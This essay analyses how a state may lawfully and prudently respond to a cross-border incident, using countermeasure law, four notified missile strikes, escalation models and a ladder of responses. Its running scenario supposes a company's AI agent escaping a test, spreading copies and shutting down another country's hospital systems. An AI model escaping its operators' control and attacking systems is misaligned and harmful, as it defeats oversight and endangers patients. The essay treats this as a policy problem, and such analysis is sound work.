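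International law limits B in both ways. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as evidence of what the law requires. Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* adds in its commentary that a clearly excessive measure may show that the injured state wanted to punish rather than obtain compliance. A measure must be proportionate to the injury even if only a larger one would work, so B could not lawfully impose the $200 million loss.

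Courts and arbitrators do not require a response to match the original wrong exactly. In the 1970s, France stopped Pan Am from switching passengers to smaller aircraft in London, and the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was economically more severe, but arbitrators accepted it in 1978, partly because France's action threatened a principle in American air agreements with many other countries. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it ruled on Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube after Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project. The court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a shared resource. If B disabled a data center that both countries' hospitals used, A could make a similar argument.

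B does not have to respond in kind. The Government of Japan holds that a state may answer a cyber operation by other means, such as suspending part of an agreement. The commission says the same of countermeasures generally in its commentary, and adds that considerations of humanity rule out many responses in kind, so B could not, for example, answer the outage by shutting down A's hospitals.

### When a company's act becomes the state's

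B may take countermeasures only if A itself broke an international obligation. A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's, but there are several exceptions:

- A instructed the company to act, or directed or controlled the operation (Article 8).
- A's law gave the company public powers, and it was using them at the time (Article 5, in the International Law Commission's numbering).
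- A adopted the company's conduct as its own afterwards (Article 11).

Control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States was not responsible for everything done by the contras, rebels it had funded and supported, even if they depended heavily on that support. *State responsibility*, the commission's commentary, explains that the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation. Suppose A's spies hired a contractor to copy hospital records, and the contractor's agent escaped A's control and shut the systems down. A would be responsible for the theft it ordered, but perhaps not for the outage.

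The law treats A's armed forces differently. Under Article 7, anything they do in an official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. If A's cyber command had run the faulty test, B could attribute the intrusion to A even though nobody ordered it. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state". That is reasonable for an accident at a private company, but too broad for an agent that a military operates.

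A can also be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm by private actors. *State responsibility* gives the example of a crowd that seizes a foreign embassy. The host government is not responsible for the crowd's act, but is responsible for failing to take the necessary steps to protect or recover the building. After Tellini's murder, jurists appointed by the League of Nations similarly concluded that Greece was responsible only if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime and catch the culprits.

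Lawyers call this duty due diligence. In a 1949 case about mines near Corfu that damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Japan, France and Germany say it does. *Due diligence*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center CCDCOE, lists Israel and New Zealand among the governments that describe it as a voluntary norm. Just Security argues that the duty "arguably" covers harm from AI agents, including malfunctions, but warns that states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen.

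In the hospital case, the systems were back at hour 9, and A's government did not know about the agent when they went down, so the government did not knowingly allow the outage. B would have a stronger argument if A had ignored earlier escapes by the same company. Once the company has told A's officials, by hour 24, those officials must make sure that every copy has stopped. If they refuse to check, B can complain about A's own conduct without having to prove that A ordered the intrusion.

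### What B must do before a countermeasure

Many unfriendly responses are lawful without any of this. B may withdraw an invitation, cut voluntary aid or expel A's diplomats even if A did nothing wrong. Lawyers call such acts retorsion. A countermeasure is different because it would break an obligation to A if A had not broken one first. Articles 49 to 53 set the main conditions, which *Countermeasures*, the commission's chapter on the subject, explains in detail:

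1. B must first call on A to stop the breach and repair the harm.
2. B must tell A that it has decided to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may send this notice together with the demand.
3. The measure must target A, be proportionate, and be reversible as far as possible. Article 50 rules out force.
4. B must suspend the measure if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. It must end the measure once A has met its obligations.

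As an exception, B may take urgent measures needed to protect its rights before giving notice or offering to talk. The commentary gives the example of a government that could empty its bank accounts if it learned that B was about to freeze them. But the exception applies only to the second condition, so by the wording of the article B still has to make its demand. CCDCOE records Austria's view that urgency may often remove the need for notice in cyberspace.

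Urgency does not excuse a mistake about who was responsible. The commission says that a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril". In the earlier calculation, B's ministers put the chance of a state operation at 35% if they received no notice from A. If they took countermeasures in 100 such cases, A's government would not have ordered the intrusion in about 65 of them. In those cases B would be breaking the law, unless A had failed in some duty of its own.

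At hour 6, with the agent still active, the plea of necessity gives B a better legal argument for disabling the servers in A. The plea lets a state break an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it does not require any wrongdoing by A. However, B could not use it if blocking the traffic at its own border would protect the hospitals equally well, or if disabling the servers would seriously harm another state's essential interests.

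If B lacks the skill to act alone, it may want help. According to Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024), allies that suffered no injury may assist B but may not take countermeasures themselves. That rule may be changing. Estonia challenged it in 2019, and ten other states have since taken positions, according to Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025). Only six of the eleven states clearly support some form of countermeasures by uninjured states.

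### Four strikes that did not start a wider war

The clearest examples of announced retaliation between rivals are military, so the law of countermeasures does not cover them. In 2020, Iran struck al-Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed American troops, and called the strike a proportionate act of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is separate from the commission's Article 51.

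| Strike | What it answered | Notice | Harm | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States on Shayrat, a Syrian air base, April 2017 | A sarin attack that killed more than 80 people | American officers told Russia shortly before, over the flight safety line | Syria's army reported six dead | No attack on American forces; Russia announced that it was suspending the line |
| Iran on al-Asad, January 2020 | The American killing of General Qassem Soleimani | An oral message to Iraq's prime minister | No deaths; more than 100 Americans with brain injuries | New sanctions but no strike |
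| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | An Israeli strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus that killed two generals | Iran claimed to have given its neighbors 72 hours | One girl badly hurt, light damage to an air base | A small strike near Isfahan |
| Iran on al-Udeid, an American base in Qatar, June 2025 | American bombing of three nuclear sites | "Early notice", according to President Trump | No casualties, damage to communications equipment | No strike on Iran |

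In Syria, Russian personnel at Shayrat would have had no warning of the cruise missiles without the notice. If the missiles had killed them, Trump would have had a crisis with Moscow as well as Damascus. The harm to Syria remains disputed. The Pentagon said the strike had damaged or destroyed a fifth of Syria's working aircraft, while Russia said that only 23 of the 59 missiles had reached the base. Syria did not retaliate, but this is weak evidence for the value of notice, because Syria had no good way to attack American ships.

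Iran's notice before its missile attack on al-Asad probably mattered less than it seemed. Al Arabiya's *Iran sent warning to Iraqi PM before attack on military base* (2020) reports that Iraq's prime minister received it after midnight and that it did not name the sites. According to Rudaw, the message came from Iran's president, and the prime minister immediately warned his commanders. The missiles began landing at about 1:30 a.m., so the warning could have given soldiers at most 90 minutes to evacuate, not the hours that The National reports. Frank McKenzie, the American commander for the region, later said he had relied on intelligence. He had delayed the evacuation until Iran bought its last satellite photograph of the day, so that its planners would not see the base emptying.

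Nobody outside Iran's leadership knows whether it meant to spare the troops. The United States Institute of Peace reports that some American officials thought Iran might have missed on purpose, and that an Iranian diplomat said it had. The top American general, Mark Milley, thought the missiles were meant to kill. McKenzie estimated that the United States might have lost 100 to 150 people without the evacuation. If he was right, American intelligence did more than Iranian restraint to keep the response small.

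False reports of the damage helped both leaders stop. Iranian television claimed 80 Americans had died, which let Tehran present the attack as revenge. Trump at first said no Americans had been hurt. WHYY later reported 34 injuries, and Israel Hayom's *Over 100 US troops diagnosed with brain injuries from Iran strike* (2020) put the count at 109. By then the crisis had passed. The military said some symptoms had appeared only after several days, so Trump's first statement may have been an honest mistake.

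Iran also tried to discourage a reply. Fortune (2020) reports that the Revolutionary Guard publicly warned Washington and its allies against retaliating. Tehran privately told the Americans through Switzerland that its response was over. But Iran's air defense crews still expected an American attack. Hours after the strike, one of them mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The message between leaders had not calmed these crews, much as Norway's notice of its rocket had failed to reach Russian crews in 1995.

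Accounts conflict over whether Iran gave advance notice of its April 2024 attack on Israel. Iran said it had given its neighbors 72 hours' notice and told Washington that the attack would be limited. Turkish, Jordanian and Iraqi officials supported the claim of advance notice, but an American official denied that Washington had received it. Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles, and Israel and its partners shot nearly all of them down. Many of the drones took hours to arrive, which also gave warning. The attack is hard to classify as proportionate or excessive because the weapons could have done far more damage than they did.

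After Iran's attack on al-Udeid, Trump thanked Iran for the warning but did not say how much notice it gave or how the warning arrived, CBS News reports. Michigan Public (2025) notes that Qatar closed its airspace hours before the attack and that the U.S. Embassy told Americans to take shelter. Doha News reports that Iran notified both Qatar and the United States, but a Qatari spokesman said that Doha had heard from Washington and not directly from Tehran, according to Egypt Independent. The spokesman counted 19 missiles, while Trump counted 14. The difference matters because Iran said the number of missiles matched the number of bombs the United States had dropped on its nuclear sites, and the United States had dropped 14 of its largest bombs.

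Here too, the first account understated the damage. Trump called the attack "very weak" and said it had done hardly any harm. PBS (2025) reports that a missile hit a dome housing secure communications equipment. The Pentagon acknowledged this 18 days after the attack, and only after the Associated Press published an analysis of satellite images. The delay gave Trump time to treat the matter as closed.

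These cases show that a government can retaliate against a much stronger rival, or one with a powerful ally, without starting an immediate spiral of retaliation. They do not show how much the advance warning helped prevent one. A government that gives a warning has usually already decided to limit the damage, so warnings will accompany restraint even when they don't cause it. Low casualties, which were partly luck, also made it easier for leaders to stop.

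Other cases don't fit this pattern well. In May 2025, India described its first strikes on Pakistan as "focused, measured and non-escalatory". Pakistan did not accept that they were proportionate. It said they had killed civilians, and four days of fighting followed. Iran and Israel exchanged limited strikes again in October 2024, and Axios reported that Israel had warned Iran through third parties before striking. Eight months later they were at war. The limited exchanges had not resolved the dispute, and Israel had learned how well its aircraft could get through Iran's defenses.

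### How matching can become escalation

Suppose each side tries to do as much harm as it suffered, but overestimates that harm by 25%. If the first harm is 1, the first reply is 1.25, which the other side perceives as about 1.56 and returns. If each side instead returns only 70% of what it perceives, each reply is 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875 times the one before.

| Reply | Full match | 70% of perceived harm |
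|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.45 |

The break-even point is 80%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If both sides stay below it, the exchange shrinks, though it can still do a great deal of damage. An endless series of replies would add up to seven times the first injury at 70%, but only about 1.7 times at 50%. Allies can undo this restraint without intending to. If B and two allies each returned 70% of what they perceived, their combined reply would be about 2.6 times the injury, even though each government thought it was holding back.

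Some laboratory evidence supports this kind of bias. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill and colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told them to apply the same force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% a turn, apparently because people feel their own pressure less strongly than someone else's. A cabinet responding to a cyberattack might show a similar bias for a different reason, since it learns more about its own hospitals than about the rival's losses. Leaders can also understate harm to their own side, as Trump did after the missile strike on al-Asad.

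### Forgiving one mistake in three

A different problem arises when each side judges the harm correctly but sometimes acts by mistake. Game theorists study it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, A and B each choose either to cooperate, which here means holding back, or to defect, which means harming the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

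A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players cooperate indefinitely if neither makes a mistake. If A's agent escapes by accident and B treats this as a defection, B retaliates in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A retaliates in the round after that, and they continue to take turns harming each other. A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both retaliating at once. Over a long enough game, the four possible combinations of moves become equally common, however rare mistakes are. Each player then cooperates only half the time and averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3.

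Occasional forgiveness breaks the cycle of retaliation, but too much makes deliberate defection profitable. Molander (1985) worked out the balance in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*. A player who deliberately defects once gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other player retaliates in the next round, the defector loses 3, by getting 0 instead of 3. If the other player forgives with probability *f*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *f*), which equals the gain of 2 when *f* is one-third. If the players forgive slightly less often than that, a deliberate defection loses more than it gains on average.

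Forgiving some defections has a large benefit. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of moves and forgives a third of the other's defections, each cooperates about 97% of the time and averages about 2.97 points a round.

B's president could not tell voters that she had forgiven A at random. Players in the model forgive at random because they cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate defection, but B sometimes can. If A sends logs that B's engineers can check, B can forgive the accidents it has good evidence for and respond to the rest. The model also assumes that the two sides will interact many times and that no single loss is ruinous. An agent that caused hundreds of deaths would make both assumptions less plausible.

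### What people will accept

Ministers may hesitate to give a pre-notified, proportionate response more because they fear voters than because they doubt its legality or logic. Surveys suggest that voters allow them some room for restraint after a cyberattack. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider asked Americans how their government should respond to attacks by different means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for another kind of attack, even when they judged the effects to be about as serious.

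Shandler and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed invented television news reports to 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only reports of a lethal attack produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. B's president could therefore probably defend a limited response in the hospital case, where no deaths have been confirmed. A limited response would be much harder to defend if an inquiry later found that a patient had died in a diverted ambulance.

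Officials make a similar distinction. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through a crisis in which a rival shot down an aircraft. They chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. This matches Trump's response in 2019. But these studies measured how people wanted to respond to an attack, not whether voters would still approve of a leader's restraint months later, after a second attack.

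### A ladder of responses to an AI incident

B can choose among responses of increasing severity. It does not have to start with the mildest if the danger is urgent, but it should know which responses still work when A has been warned.

| Response | In the hospital case | Would it normally break an obligation to A? | Can B announce it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private demand | Stop the agent, preserve the logs, reply by a set date | No | The demand is the notice |
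| Claims against the company | Hospitals sue, and regulators investigate | No | Yes, after telling the company to preserve evidence |
| Public accusation | B publishes its evidence and expels diplomats | No | Yes, and the threat may get an answer |
| Suspended access | B bars the company's AI agents from its networks | Only if a trade agreement protects them | Yes, with a date |
| Trade sanctions | B stops buying some of A's exports | Often | Yes |
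| Asset freeze | B blocks A's state funds in its banks | Usually | Only in general terms, or A will move the money |
| Cyber operation | B disables servers in A | Probably, though states disagree about the rule | Only in general terms, or A can defend the servers |

Claims against the company fit an accident better than measures against the state, because they put the loss on those who ran the test. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that American suits over escaped agents would probably depend on proving negligence. The injured party would have to show that the laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Regulators could also act against a company that had misrepresented its safeguards. But such cases take years, and a foreign court may be unable to make the company pay.

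Suspending access to AI systems is faster but can hurt many bystanders. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees and in effect disabled the models for every customer. The case shows how quickly a government can cut off access and how hard it is to do so selectively, although the US was not responding to a rival's incident. If B's hospitals use other products from A's company, advance notice of a ban gives them time to switch. It also gives A a chance to hand over the logs before it begins.

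Cyber operations benefit most from secrecy, but secret operations are also the easiest to misread. A cannot tell whether the failure of one group of servers is B's whole response or the start of a larger attack. B can reduce this danger by giving a general warning days before and a precise explanation as soon as it acts. B might warn that it will disable any server from which the agent is still attacking B's hospitals. In the later message, B would list the affected servers, state that the operation is over, and provide contact details for its engineers in case the operation has damaged something else. B should send that message to A's network defenders as well as its leaders.

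A state could not use the same legal argument to justify sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already occurred.

Each response also needs a stated condition for ending it. If B suspends access until A "behaves responsibly", A won't know what would satisfy B, and ministers in B can keep adding demands. B could instead promise to restore access within 48 hours of receiving logs that match its own records. A may still refuse, but its leaders will know what B wants, and B's president will find it harder to turn a response to an accident into a permanent trade barrier.
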